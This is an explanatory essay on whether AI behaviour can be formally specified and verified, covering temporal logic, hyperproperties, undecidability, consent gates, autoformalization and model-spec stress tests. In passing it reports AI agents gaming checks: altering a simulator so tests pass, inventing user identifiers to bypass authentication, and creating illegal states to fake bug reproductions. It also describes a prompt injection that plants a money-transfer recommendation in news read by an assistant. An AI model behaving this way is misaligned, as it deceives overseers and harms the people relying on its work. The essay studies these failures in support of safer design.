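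The theorem shows how much harm an omission can do, but it doesn't prove that people must omit something, because that is an assumption of the model. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell think complete objectives are impractical if not impossible, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, had already compared the problem to writing contracts, which never cover every circumstance. People can work with incomplete contracts because a structure outside them helps fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to be able to draw on such a structure too.

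Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that revising the objective can help. At each step, people give the machine an objective with only two attributes, the one where a little more would help most and the one where it would help least. The machine leaves the rest alone. If the hospital starts with (8, 3, 1), the machine first balances x and z, which gives (4.5, 3, 4.5). Balancing x and y next gives (3.75, 3.75, 4.5). The hours approach (4, 4, 4), although no objective included all three jobs. Neth replies that people use incomplete objectives because they can't measure everything they care about, yet this method requires them to know at every step how much every attribute matters.

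*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) proposes training a system on some measures of good behaviour and testing it on others it hasn't seen. A hidden measure of z would expose an agent that had learned to care only about x and y, but the test would catch neglect of the fourth job only if somebody had included a measure sensitive to it.

### Rules that compare several traces

A specification language may also be unable to express a requirement. The hospital might want the agent's replies to insurers to reveal nothing about a patient's record, but no formula about a single trace can express this.

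Suppose the record contains one fact, whether the patient has diabetes, and the agent can send the insurer letter A or letter B. There are four possible traces. Now compare three agents:

| Agent | Patient has diabetes | Patient doesn't | Reveals the diagnosis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Letter A | Letter A | No |
| 2 | Letter B | Letter B | No |
| 3 | Letter A | Letter B | Yes |

A property of single traces that accepts agent 1 must permit both traces with letter A. If it also accepts agent 2, it must permit both traces with letter B. It therefore permits all four traces, so it also accepts agent 3. Agent 3's leak lies in the difference between its traces, none of which is wrong on its own.

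Computer scientists call such a requirement a *hyperproperty*. An ordinary property is a set of traces, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of traces, so it classifies everything an agent could do, taken together. HyperLTL, an extension of temporal logic, can express many hyperproperties because its formulas can refer to several traces at once. With π and π′ for two traces of the same agent, the hospital could write:

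**∀π ∀π′ ( G(request in π = request in π′) → G(reply in π = reply in π′) )**

The symbol ∀ means "for all". If two traces contain the same requests from the insurer, they must contain the same replies, whatever is in the patient's record. Agent 3 fails because the same request gets letter A in one trace and letter B in the other.

Engineers whose tools check only single traces can sometimes run two copies of the agent side by side, giving both the same requests but different records. They treat the pair as one system and check that the two replies always match, which is an ordinary property of the combined trace. An auditor who has only the log of one run can't do this, because the log doesn't show what the agent would have replied if the record had been different.

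Hyperproperties also explain why a specification that leaves choices open can cause problems. A rule that permits either letter permits agent 3, which signals through its choice of letter. Similarly, the seL4 developers had to settle the kernel's open choices before they could prove confidentiality.

The formula is stricter than the hospital probably intended. An agent that picked its greeting at random would violate it, even though the greeting revealed nothing. The hospital would also have to write an exception if the insurer is entitled to know whether a treatment took place. People still have to decide what the agent may reveal, but the obstacle in the example is a limit of single-trace languages, not of formal specification in general. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition avoids this limit because their specifications apply to a whole policy together with a world model.

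No language can express every property, where a property is a set of infinite traces. Each formula in a language is a finite string of symbols, so one could list them all in order. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no such list can cover every set of infinite traces, so some properties have no formula. English has the same limit because its sentences are also finite strings. Nobody can ask in words for a property that no text can specify, so this limit gives little reason to prefer prose to formulas.

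### Requirements without a short description

A more practical worry is that a requirement might have a formula too long for anyone to write or read. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a one-line program can print it.

Most objects have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs more than ten bits shorter, so fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits. Most rules have no short description either. If a case consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, there are about a billion possible cases, and a rule that assigned each an arbitrary verdict would normally need about a billion bits to write down.

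*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) suggests that machine learning can encode procedures that are hard for people to describe. It also cites Polanyi's paradox, "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a nurse may be able to see that a patient is agreeing only to end the conversation without being able to list the signs.

The counting argument concerns arbitrary rules, but human requirements aren't arbitrary. People learn what counts as pressure from a limited number of examples and apply it to new cases, which would be impossible if their judgments had no pattern. A neural network that reproduced the nurse's judgments would be a finite, mathematically exact description of them, though nobody could read it. Philosophers have long argued about whether any set of rules can codify ethics, and Brcic and Yampolskiy's table lists the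 claim as unproven.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore favour specialised systems, whose few tasks people can specify, and call for specified governance of the systems that remain hard to specify.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) tries to calculate how much information a safe objective needs. It considers objectives that reward outcomes regardless of the actions that lead to them, and an agent capable enough to find the best plan for any objective. In the paper's example, such an agent maintains an energy grid's software, and its objective rewards fewer outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them. It then changes the simulator so the tests still pass.

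They prove that an objective which keeps results above a safety threshold t has to contain at least this much information about what people want:

**bits ≥ (1 ÷ a) × D**

- **a** is the *attainability*, the chance that a capable agent aiming at one particular outcome could bring it about. It is an average over possible environments, for the outcome where it is highest.
- **D** is t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q)). It grows as q gets smaller.
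- **q** measures how well people fare if a capable agent pursues an objective that has nothing to do with what they want. Marklund and colleagues expect it to be close to zero.

The factor 1/a is there because the first safe outcome on the designer's list may be impossible in the agent's environment. The objective then has to identify more safe outcomes until it includes one that the agent can bring about.

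If t is 0.5, q is 0.01 and a is one in a million, then D is 2.33 and the bound is 2.33 million bits. That is about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. Marklund and colleagues get impractically large figures because they suppose that identifying one outcome could take terabytes and that the list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem is therefore most worrying if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare, which is an assumption about the world that the proof can't establish.

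It also assumes that the value of one outcome provides no information about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues call this a limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes form known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. The value of one group still provides no information about the value of another. Real requirements have far more structure. For example, the one-line requirement "No release without consent" is enough to judge an enormous number of possible histories.

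The consent rule also restricts an action, and the theorem doesn't cover objectives that evaluate actions directly. Marklund and colleagues show that limited capability also helps. Under mild conditions, an objective with even a little information can make people better off than before if the agent doesn't optimise it too hard. The theorem is therefore a serious argument against giving an unrestricted agent a fixed list of desired outcomes, but a much weaker one against specifying what an agent must not do.

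### A proof that nobody can specify harm

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, claims that complete specification of harm is impossible, however good the algorithms or the data. The argument uses two quantities from information theory:

- **H(O)**, the *entropy* of the truth about harm, measures how uncertain people are about whether a case is harmful before they know anything about it. If half of all cases are harmful, H(O) is one bit.
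- **I(O; I)**, the *mutual information*, measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once people know what the specification contains about harm.

Young's theorem states that if the truth about harm (O) is external to the specification (I), their mutual information, I(O; I), is always smaller than the entropy of O, H(O). Young's proof sketch argues that O contains information the specification lacks because O is external. A perfect specification would lack none of that information, so no specification is perfect.

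If "external" means only that something other than the specification determines what is harmful, it doesn't follow from the first step that the specification is missing any information. Suppose a health ministry decides that a release is harmful exactly when it lacks a second signature. The ministry's decision is external to the hospital's software, but the hospital can copy the rule word for word into its specification. If half of all releases lack the signature, both quantities equal one bit. The theorem holds only if "external" means that the specification can't contain everything about harm, which is what Young set out to prove.

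A domain where nothing is harmful is an even simpler counterexample. H(O) is zero there, and mutual information can't be negative, so I(O; I) can't be less than H(O). Standard information theory guarantees only that I(O; I) is less than *or equal to* H(O), and Young writes the relation this way in a later passage on how to test it.

Young also defines the *semantic entropy* of a word, which measures how widely its meaning varies. If half of the people consulted take "harm" to mean physical injury, a quarter emotional distress and a quarter financial loss, the semantic entropy is 1.5 bits. In Young's triage example, a hospital can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries, and "minimise harm" doesn't determine which to choose. But a drafter can choose one meaning and formalise it exactly. Semantic entropy doesn't determine whether others will accept that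 choice, which is a question about adequacy. Young labels the claims that depend on semantic entropy as conjectures.

Young proposes to judge a system by the ratio of I(O; I) to H(O), with a higher ratio meaning better alignment. This measure would be dangerous on its own, because a specification that labelled every harmful case safe and every safe case harmful would score a perfect 1. Anyone who knew its verdicts could work out the correct ones by reversing them. The ratio also doesn't account for severity, so a mistake about a late letter can count as much as one about a death.

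### Checks that no general method can do

Other results concern how hard it is to check compliance. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) reports that Agarwal (2026) proved two limits on deciding whether a system has a non-trivial alignment property for all inputs. The task is NP-hard for feed-forward neural networks, so no known method is fast in every case. It is undecidable for systems that can run any program, so no method could give the right answer in every case, however long it ran. Agarwal also showed that a finite number of observations can't generally certify such a property when the possible inputs are unlimited.

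Suppose an agent runs a program and releases every record if the program stops. The agent is safe exactly when the program runs forever, so a method for determining whether any such agent is safe would also determine whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved that no method can do this for every program, so the safety of such agents is undecidable. *Rice's theorem* extends this result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute.

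Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that checking the safety of a capable AI system is coNP-complete. One bad input is enough to show that a system is unsafe, but there is no known method that is generally fast for showing that no bad input exists. If each input is made up of 100 yes-or-no values, there are about 10³⁰ possible inputs to rule out.

These results assume the kind of specification that Galois's engineers found so hard to obtain. Yao defines a function that assigns each output a degree of harm, and calls a system safe if that degree is zero for every input. If the results are correct, they show that even a perfect definition of harm wouldn't provide a general method for checking systems against it, but they don't show that such a definition is impossible.

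One of Yao's arguments does concern specification. He points out that developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for complex behaviour. To make a system safe, he argues, they would need examples that mark the boundaries of every rule, and nobody could produce those without the list. He overlooks that people can recognise cases without being able to list the rules. Someone who can't define pressure can still label particular conversations as containing it or not, and a system can generalise from those labels, though not with guaranteed accuracy.

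Yao also argues that safe systems make up a vanishingly small share of all possible systems, like a line in a plane. That would matter if developers picked systems at random, but they can choose deliberately, just as a person can choose a point on a line even though the line has no area. His account of safety rules also seems inconsistent, since he calls safety "a highly compressible concept" in one place and describes its rules as incompressible in another.

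Großmann notes that the complexity results are about worst cases and don't imply that every restricted system is hard to verify. He gives the example of checking a system against a temporal logic formula, which is hard in general but which engineers have done for decades. Developers can also design a system so that the proof is easy, instead of having to verify whatever system they are given.

The hospital could put a small gate between the AI model and the records. The gate stores one bit per patient, which is 1 if there is a valid consent, and updates it at every step:

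**valid now = consent now, or (valid before and no withdrawal now)**

The gate blocks any release when the bit is 0. Three yes-or-no facts determine the new bit, so a person can check all eight combinations by hand. The result always matches the consent rule, even when a consent and a withdrawal occur at the same step. Whether the model will ever request a forbidden release may be undecidable, but nobody needs to know because the gate would block it.

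The proof assumes that records can't leave by another route and that the log is accurate. A gate is also little help with a rule about consequences. Großmann cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) that no general method can decide at runtime whether an action will cause harm. "Harm" here covers everything that might follow from the action, which a gate can't look up in a log. A hospital that wants a checkable rule may have to accept one narrower than what it cares about, so a limit on verification can restrict the specifications people use.

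### What Gödel's theorems allow

Steve Omohundro has claimed the opposite, that if a system has a safety property, a formal proof of it must exist. He appeals to Kurt Gödel's *completeness theorem*. If he were right, undecidability would only mean that proofs can be hard to find.

The completeness theorem applies to first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not". If a statement is true in every possible world where a set of axioms is true, it can be proved from those axioms. Logicians call these worlds *models* of the axioms.

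A system's safety property only has to hold in the real world. Suppose the hospital's agent never releases a record after a withdrawal by phone, but only because no patient ever withdraws by phone. The property holds, but if the axioms don't cover how patients behave, it fails in other models, where a patient phones and the agent releases the record. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a proof of it. The hospital could add an axiom that no patient withdraws by phone, but it would need evidence for this from outside the logic.

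The gap remains for pure software with no patients involved. Gödel's *incompleteness theorems* show that some true statements of arithmetic can't be proved from any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. This doesn't conflict with the completeness theorem, which covers only statements that are true in every model of the axioms. An unprovable truth holds for the ordinary whole numbers but fails in some other model of the same axioms.

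Turing's result implies that, for any fixed set of correct axioms, some agents are safe even though no proof from those axioms shows it. Consider agents that each run a program and release every record if the program stops. Suppose that every true statement of the form "this agent never releases a record" had a proof from the axioms. Two computers could then test any such agent. The first would run the agent and wait for a release, while the second would go through all possible proofs in order, looking for one that no release ever happens. One of them would eventually succeed, which would show whether the agent's program stops. Turing proved that no test can do this for every program.

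If a set of axioms is consistent, one can construct a safe agent whose safety the axioms can't prove. The agent searches for a contradiction in the axioms and releases every record if it finds one. It is safe because consistent axioms contain no contradiction. But Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that the axioms can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that the agent is safe either. Stronger axioms might prove it, but the same construction would then produce a new agent whose safety they can't prove.

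Omohundro's claim holds for bounded computations. If an agent runs for 1,000 steps and has a finite number of possible inputs, a record of every possible run proves any property that all the runs share. With 100 yes-or-no inputs, that record would cover about 10³⁰ runs, so the proof exists but nobody could write it out. Real computers are also bounded in this sense because they have finite memory, as long as one ignores the world around them.

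Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude from the limits of deduction that no one can have a 100 percent guarantee of security. This conclusion is too strong if it means that no safety property can be proved. Incompleteness implies that some true statements lack a proof, but not that any particular statement does, and a hospital is unlikely to buy the agent that searches for contradictions. An engineer who knows why a design is safe has at least the outline of a proof, and can often change the design if a step is too hard to prove. The consent gate has a proof for this reason, and its designers can find it without the completeness theorem.

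## How well specifications written for today's systems capture what was meant

The consent gate resembles the rules that engineers now write for AI agents. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, set out a research agenda for making agents reliable with methods from programming languages. These are some of the rules they found in published work:

| What the rule controls | Example |
|---|---|
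| Permissions | An agent can't delete a resource unless it owns that resource |
| Delegation | A sub-agent never gets a capability that its parent lacks |
| Order of actions | An agent authenticates a customer before it retrieves the customer's order |
| Data flow | No outgoing message contains anything derived from a confidential source |
| Budget | Spending on tool calls stays within the remaining budget |

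For one customer, the rule about retrieving orders has almost the same form as the hospital's consent rule:

**G( retrieve → (true S authenticated) )**

Because "true" holds at every step, the part in brackets requires only an authentication at this step or an earlier one. The rule catches an agent that looks up an order before checking who is asking. If an agent makes up a customer's identifier and the software accepts it, the rule misses this because the log contains an authentication.

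*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. In one study, agents invented user identifiers to get past authentication checks, and found other unsafe routes when software blocked the direct one. The software intercepted up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly.

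Another system in the review, Agent-C, makes the agent generate a permitted tool call in place of a forbidden one. With Agent-C, GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7 to 100 percent, and its task completion score rose from 66.1 to 70.6 percent. But full compliance doesn't show that the rules were the right ones. Dantas and colleagues give the lowest certainty rating to seven of the field's nine main claims, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains.

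Barke and Murali describe an agent that reads an email, leaks a password and then sends its reply. If the log only has terms for reading and sending emails, the run passes, just as the consent rule doesn't cover who receives a record. They suggest forbidding every action that nobody has explicitly allowed, which would stop the agent from leaking the password as a separate action. But if the agent wrote the password into its reply, it would only be reading and sending emails, so the designers would also need a data-flow rule.

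Even when a specification uses the right terms, the same run can pass or fail depending on how the software logs it. Suppose a rule forbids acquiring a file twice without releasing it in between. An agent acquires a file and hands the work to a sub-agent, which also acquires the file. If the logging software records the first agent's release before the sub-agent starts, the run passes. If it records the release after the sub-agent finishes, the run fails. Someone therefore has to decide which trace describes the run.

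Sometimes nobody has written a rule. Kumar and Jha (2026), in *The Missing Layer*, imagine an AI assistant that summarises news for a financial firm's client briefings. An attacker plants a news item that tells AI assistants to recommend a money transfer. The assistant puts the recommendation in a draft, a busy manager sends it, and the transfer goes through before the firm notices. Kumar and Jha argue that a checkable rule would have prevented this: news may inform a summary but may not produce recommendations to act. They blame the failure on the lack of a shared discipline for writing such rules.

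This is only partly convincing. Software can track which text came from the news service, but a summary is supposed to contain that text, so the rule also needs a test for what counts as a recommendation. That test would probably be a learned predicate, which an attacker could try to fool.

### Translating requirements with AI

Few hospitals or banks employ people who can write temporal logic. *Autoformalization*, in which an AI system translates natural-language statements into a formal language, could help them. In outline, it works like this:

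1. Someone states the requirement, for example "Don't release a record after the patient has withdrawn consent."
2. The AI system chooses the basic facts, here *release*, *consent* and *withdrawn*, and ties each one to an event in the log.
3. It writes a formula.
4. A parser checks that the formula is well formed.
5. A person or a test checks whether the formula means what the requirement meant.

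Meaning can get lost in the second and third steps, and a parser won't notice. Here are two well-formed translations of the hospital's sentence:

- **Formula A:** G( withdrawn → G ¬release )
- **Formula B:** G( release → (¬withdrawn S consent) )

| Trace | Formula A | Formula B |
|---|---|---|
| consent, withdrawn, consent, release | Fails | Passes |
| release, with no consent at all | Passes | Fails |

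Formula A follows the sentence word for word, but under it a single withdrawal blocks all later releases, even if the patient consents again, and a patient who never consented has no protection. Formula B, the original consent rule, is probably closer to what the hospital meant, although the sentence doesn't mention that patients have to consent first.

*Natural Language Should Not Fully Replace Formal Languages* (Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend, 2026), a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes two reasons for leaving something out of a request. The speaker may not care about it, or may expect the listener to infer it. The hospital doesn't mention the time of day because any time will do, or the initial consent because it thinks that's obvious. Both omissions look the same to an AI translator, which has to guess the reason for each.

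Developers can avoid free translation by having people write in a restricted form of English with a fixed formal meaning. *Trustworthy Formal Natural Language Specifications* (2023) lists three ways this can fall short. The system may reject good sentences, accept sentences that people would consider invalid, or interpret a sentence differently than people would. Any restricted language has to reject some good sentences. The writer notices these rejections and can rephrase, but may get no warning when the system misinterprets a sentence.

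The review by Dantas and colleagues reports results from Planetarium, a benchmark in which AI models translate descriptions of planning tasks into PDDL, a formal language for such tasks. GPT-4o's translations were well formed in 96.1 percent of cases but had the right meaning in only 24.8 percent, so about three in four of the translations that a parser would accept were wrong. The best model with extra training for the task got the meaning right in 34.2 percent of cases.

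Leading models produce well-formed temporal logic formulas more than 90 percent of the time, but many of these formulas don't capture the intended property. Some tools reduce these errors by asking the user about unclear requirements or splitting complicated sentences into simpler ones, but Dantas and colleagues found no study that got the rate of wrong meanings below 10 percent for open-ended tasks.

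GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do considerably better. Planetarium also tests descriptions of planning tasks rather than safety rules. It checks the meaning of each translation by comparing it with a correct formula that somebody has already written, so a hospital could not use this method for a new requirement that has no such formula.

### Specifications that AI derives from existing software

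AI systems do much better when they can test a specification against something. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Specula*, built a system in which AI agents write specifications for existing software and use them to find bugs. The agents use TLA+, a language for describing the states a system can be in and the steps between them. Specula works in a loop:

1. Agents read the code, comments, tests and bug reports, and write *invariants*, which are properties that must hold in every state the system can reach.
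2. They write a model of the software that includes the details relevant to those invariants.
3. They run the real software, record traces and check that the model allows them.
4. A model checker searches the model for states that violate an invariant.
5. Agents try to make the real software behave in the same way. If they can't, they look for an error in the model or the invariant.

Cheng and colleagues applied Specula to 48 systems, including the database MongoDB, and report 249 bugs, 207 of them new. One was a deadlock that had been in a library of the GCC compiler for about five years. A check took a median of 3.7 hours and cost a median of $57, whereas the researchers had previously needed months to write specifications like Specula's by hand. On five of the systems, Specula with Claude Opus 4.8 found 62 bugs, while the same model with only the standard TLA+ tools found 3.

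They report no false positives, because the agents reproduced every bug in the real software. But reproducing a bug only shows that the behaviour occurs, not that it is wrong. Developers had confirmed 68 of the 89 bugs reported to them and fixed 24.

The AI-written models contained many errors at first. According to Cheng and colleagues, agents invent execution paths, oversimplify how processes run in parallel and fall back on textbook models from their training data. Specula had to repair its model for all 48 systems and its invariants for 36 of them. Of the violations that the agents tried to reproduce, 47.5 percent were real bugs. For another 48.8 percent, the agents concluded that the software was fine and corrected the model or the invariant.

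A repair can also make a model worse. In one case, an agent made its model match a recorded trace by letting a server overwrite part of its log unconditionally. The change also allowed a delayed message to delete an entry that the servers were required to keep. The model checker caught the error because the deletion violated another invariant.

Invariants can be wrong because nobody has thought of the exceptions. An agent working on SONiC, an operating system for network switches, assumed that a link's two gateways are never both on standby. The model checker kept finding legitimate situations in which both are, such as a handover after a failure. The agent needed four revisions to get the rule right.

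### A rule and the comment above it

One of Specula's published invariants is for Etcd-Raft, software that keeps copies of a log on several servers. An entry is *committed* once the system promises not to lose it. In ordinary notation, the rule is:

**For every server s: commitIndex[s] ≤ durable_storage[s]**

The left side is the number of the last entry that the server treats as committed, and the right side is the number of the last entry on its disk. A server violates the rule if it treats an entry as committed before writing it to its own disk.

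However, the comment above the rule reads "Any committed entry is on a majority's durable storage", which is a different requirement. Suppose there are three servers:

| Situation | The formula | The comment |
|---|---|---|
| Server 1 treats five entries as committed and has all five on disk. Servers 2 and 3 have nothing. | Satisfied | Violated |
| Server 1 treats five entries as committed but has only four on disk. Servers 2 and 3 have all five on disk. | Violated | Satisfied |

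The printed formula may be simplified, and another invariant may catch the first situation. But anyone who approved the rule after reading only the comment would have approved a rule that differs from the formula.

The corresponding rule for MongoDB shows a different limitation. As with PDF, the working software departs from the textbook. To save time, MongoDB can treat an entry as committed once most servers hold it in memory, before they write it to disk. Specula worked out from the project's revision history that this was deliberate and wrote a weaker rule that requires only that the entry be in the server's own log.

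Specula takes the software's code, documents and history as the ground truth, so it can find places where a system departs from what its developers intended. That is reasonable for finding bugs, because the developers wouldn't regard their own design as a bug. However, Specula can't determine whether anyone else would accept the developers' intentions. A customer who expects committed data to survive a power cut, for example, might not accept a design that can lose it.

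### Knowing when a specification is finished

In *SpecFirst*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which an AI agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its code. The agent gets the documentation and a copy of the program that it can run but not inspect. Agents normally switch between exploring the program and writing the new one, and they often miss or forget details.

SpecFirst splits the work between two agents. The first explores by trying extreme inputs, provoking error messages, combining options and comparing the outputs for similar inputs. It then writes a specification in structured prose, with headings such as "Error patterns" and "Edge cases", and the second agent builds the program from it. On a benchmark of 200 programs, this raised the average share of tests passed for all four AI models that the researchers tried. For GPT-5.5, the share rose from 59.0 to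 65.1 percent.

Unusually, the exploring agent can answer almost any single question about correct behaviour by running the original program. But Chen and colleagues point out that no external judge can tell whether the specification covers everything the program does. The agent normally decides for itself when to stop. Across the four models, its experiments had run only 55 to 58 percent of the program's lines of code on average by that point. Some of the other lines may hardly matter, but the agent had no experimental evidence about them.

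The hospital is in a harder position because it has no program to check whether patients would accept a particular release. It has to ask people about individual cases and decide when it has asked about enough cases.

### How often written guidelines leave a case open

Developers who keep their rules in natural language avoid the translation step, but the model then has to interpret the text. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works by having AI models write requests that set two values from a list of 3,307 against each other. In one request, a user wants to promise a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will cut IT costs by 50 percent. Twelve AI models answered more than 300,000 of these requests, and their answers diverged substantially in over 70,000 cases.

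The researchers checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec to find out whether the written rules were at fault. They describe the Model Spec as the only detailed specification publicly available. Three AI judges read the complete Model Spec and voted on each answer. The researchers were most interested in requests where all five models failed, because when several different answers all break the rules, the rules may leave no acceptable answer.

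| Sample of 1,000 requests | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

"Failed" here includes answers that the judges considered ambiguous. All five OpenAI models failed on 9.7 percent of the requests where they disagreed most. The figure was 49.4 percent if a single judge's objection was enough to count as a failure.

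These percentages don't show how often the Model Spec contradicts itself in ordinary use, because every request was designed to create a conflict. Five models trained by the same company may make the same mistake. A difficult request can also cause both disagreement and failures even when the rules are clear.

When the researchers read individual cases, they found contradictions. Under the Model Spec, for example, models are to assume that users have good intentions but also to restrict dangerous information. If a request could serve either research or harm, a model may break one of these principles whether it answers or refuses.

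Disagreement between the judges is more direct evidence that the text leaves cases open. Claude 4 Sonnet objected to 48.1 percent of 5,000 answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 36.5 percent and OpenAI's o3 to 35.5 percent. Any two judges agreed about 72 percent of the time on average. That sounds high, but judges who objected to 40 percent of answers at random would still agree 52 percent of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). A measure called *Fleiss's kappa* corrects for this:

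**κ = (0.72 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the model's answer because it contained no false statements, but Claude rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than carelessness.

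The rules can also be clear but require too little. When a user in danger wanted to build a weapon for self-defence, all five OpenAI models refused. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves, while others offered no alternative. The judges found all the answers compliant, although some were much more useful to a frightened person.

### When formal language is cheaper than prose

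Developers can make written rules more precise by adding definitions and examples, but the text gets longer. Wagner and colleagues prove that beyond a certain level of detail, natural language can't be more compact than a formal language. The threshold is:

**σ\* = H + R − Δ**

- **H** is the information, in bits, needed to identify one particular result completely.
- **R** is the formal language's *redundancy*, the extra length it needs because it isn't perfectly compact.
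- **Δ** is the *translation gap*, the extra length natural language needs because it also has to be suitable for talking about everything else.

If a task requires only σ bits of information about the result, a prose description needs at least σ + Δ bits. A formal description always needs H + R bits because it specifies the result completely. Prose can therefore be shorter only when σ is less than H + R − Δ.

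If H is 100 bits, R is 10 and Δ is 30, the threshold is 80 and the formal description takes 110 bits. Prose might need as few as 50 bits for a task that requires 20, but it needs at least 120 for a task that requires 90. In an extreme case, describing an arbitrary picture of 250 by 250 pixels exactly would take at least 300,000 characters, about as many as a novel.

The theorem is about length and doesn't address whether people understand the text or whether it matches what they want. As Wagner and colleagues acknowledge, formal languages take effort to learn, which may raise the threshold. The crossover also depends on the formal language being compact. If R is larger than Δ, prose could be shorter even for a complete description.

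The theorem compares prose with formal text that fixes the result completely, such as a program or a list of every pixel's colour. But a formal safety specification can be exact and still leave almost everything open, as the one-line consent rule does, so the theorem doesn't show when a hospital should replace its guidelines with formulas.

Their practical advice to combine the two does carry over. The hospital could use a formula for releasing records and prose for the tone of the agent's messages, where many different results are fine. Just making prose look more formal seems to achieve little. In a small test by Chen and colleagues on 50 programs, 61.7 percent of tests passed with specifications built around words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD", compared with 62.6 percent with plain headings.

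### Bad rules and broken rules

Chen and colleagues examined 50 failed tests by hand. In 20 of them, the specification had left something out, described something wrongly or been too vague. Four other failures came from the test environment. In the remaining 26, the specification was correct and complete, but the second agent's program did not follow it. Better wording alone may not fix these failures, which make up more than half of the total.

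AI systems may also break very clear instructions. Cheng and colleagues ran Specula with a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and told it not to create a faulty state itself when trying to reproduce a suspected bug. In 33 of the 39 cases where the suspected bug wasn't real, the agents followed the instructions and eventually recognised the mistake. In the other six, they put the software into an illegal state to make the reproduction succeed. Claude Opus 4.8 never did this with the same instructions.

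The distinction matters for the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, after which OpenAI set out to revise its safety rules. If an agent notes that an action is outside its permitted scope and takes it anyway, defining the scope more precisely won't stop it. Stopping it requires a gate that blocks the action, or training that keeps the agent within its scope. If nobody had told the agent which systems were out of bounds, the specification would be at fault, and a gate enforcing it would allow the action.

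### Harm to people

Most of this evidence is about the behaviour of software. Barke and Murali limit their agenda to problems that engineers can define in computational terms, such as leaked secrets and missing permissions. They think people can formally specify some social harms, such as certain violations of privacy or fairness, but not all. Their counterexample is graphic images, because what counts as graphic depends on the culture.

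Specula's invariants are about databases, networks and other infrastructure, and SpecFirst's tests are about command-line programs. The stress test includes requests that could lead to someone getting hurt, but AI models wrote those requests and judged the answers. Dantas and colleagues mention a study in which 12 users made better plans with the help of a model checker and were more satisfied with them. These results are evidence that the model checker was useful, but they don't show whether the rules protected anyone.

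None of these experiments tested adequacy by asking the people affected. A hospital could do this by generating a few hundred releases that satisfy its consent rule, including some where the patient gave in after the fortieth message, and asking patients which ones they object to. The test would cover only the kinds of release that somebody thought to generate, and the patients might disagree with one another.

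## Whether a formal language can represent differing values

When patients disagree about which releases are acceptable, the hospital can adopt one group's view or try to write the disagreement into the specification. Whether a formal language can express that disagreement is a separate question from whose view the hospital should adopt.

### What people disagree about

The best-known evidence comes from the Moral Machine, an online experiment that asked people what a self-driving car should do when every option kills someone. It drew 1.3 million respondents from 233 countries and territories, though *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* reports that only 51,122 answered all 13 of their dilemmas.

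According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, people around the world shared nine preferences. The strongest were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. But three groups of countries, labelled Western, Eastern and Southern, gave these preferences different weights. For instance, Western participants were much more likely to strongly prefer saving the larger number. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) also reports that 70,000 responses to dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several followed the same overall pattern everywhere, but that the strength of the preferences varied substantially between countries.

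These results suggest that disagreements will arise when shared preferences conflict. If everybody prefers saving more lives and saving the young, they will agree whenever only one of these preferences is at stake. But if a car has to choose between one child and two pensioners, the answer depends on how much weight each person gives to each preference.

The data come from visitors to a website, who aren't a representative sample, and a country's average hides the disagreement within it. The causes of differences between countries are also uncertain. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* found that Japanese respondents gave pedestrians much higher priority than British respondents did. This could reflect communitarian values, news about accidents involving elderly drivers, or lower car ownership in Japan. Agreement doesn't make a preference suitable for a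 safety rule either. One of the nine shared preferences was for sparing people of high social status over those of low status.

AI models also differ in how closely their answers match those of people in particular countries. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, compared the distribution of a model's answers with people's answers to the World Values Survey. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, Google's 2022 model PaLM came closest to respondents in Russia and Vietnam and was furthest from those in the Netherlands. PaLM's answers about the importance of religion also changed with the wording of the question, so such results partly reflect the wording. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025), which compares models' moral reasoning across languages, cautions that such differences are patterns in model behaviour and don't prove that a community has fixed moral views.

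The hospital might serve two communities that disagree about who has to consent. Patients in one expect to decide alone who sees their records, while patients in the other expect their family to decide with them. Each community could regard the other's rule as unsafe.

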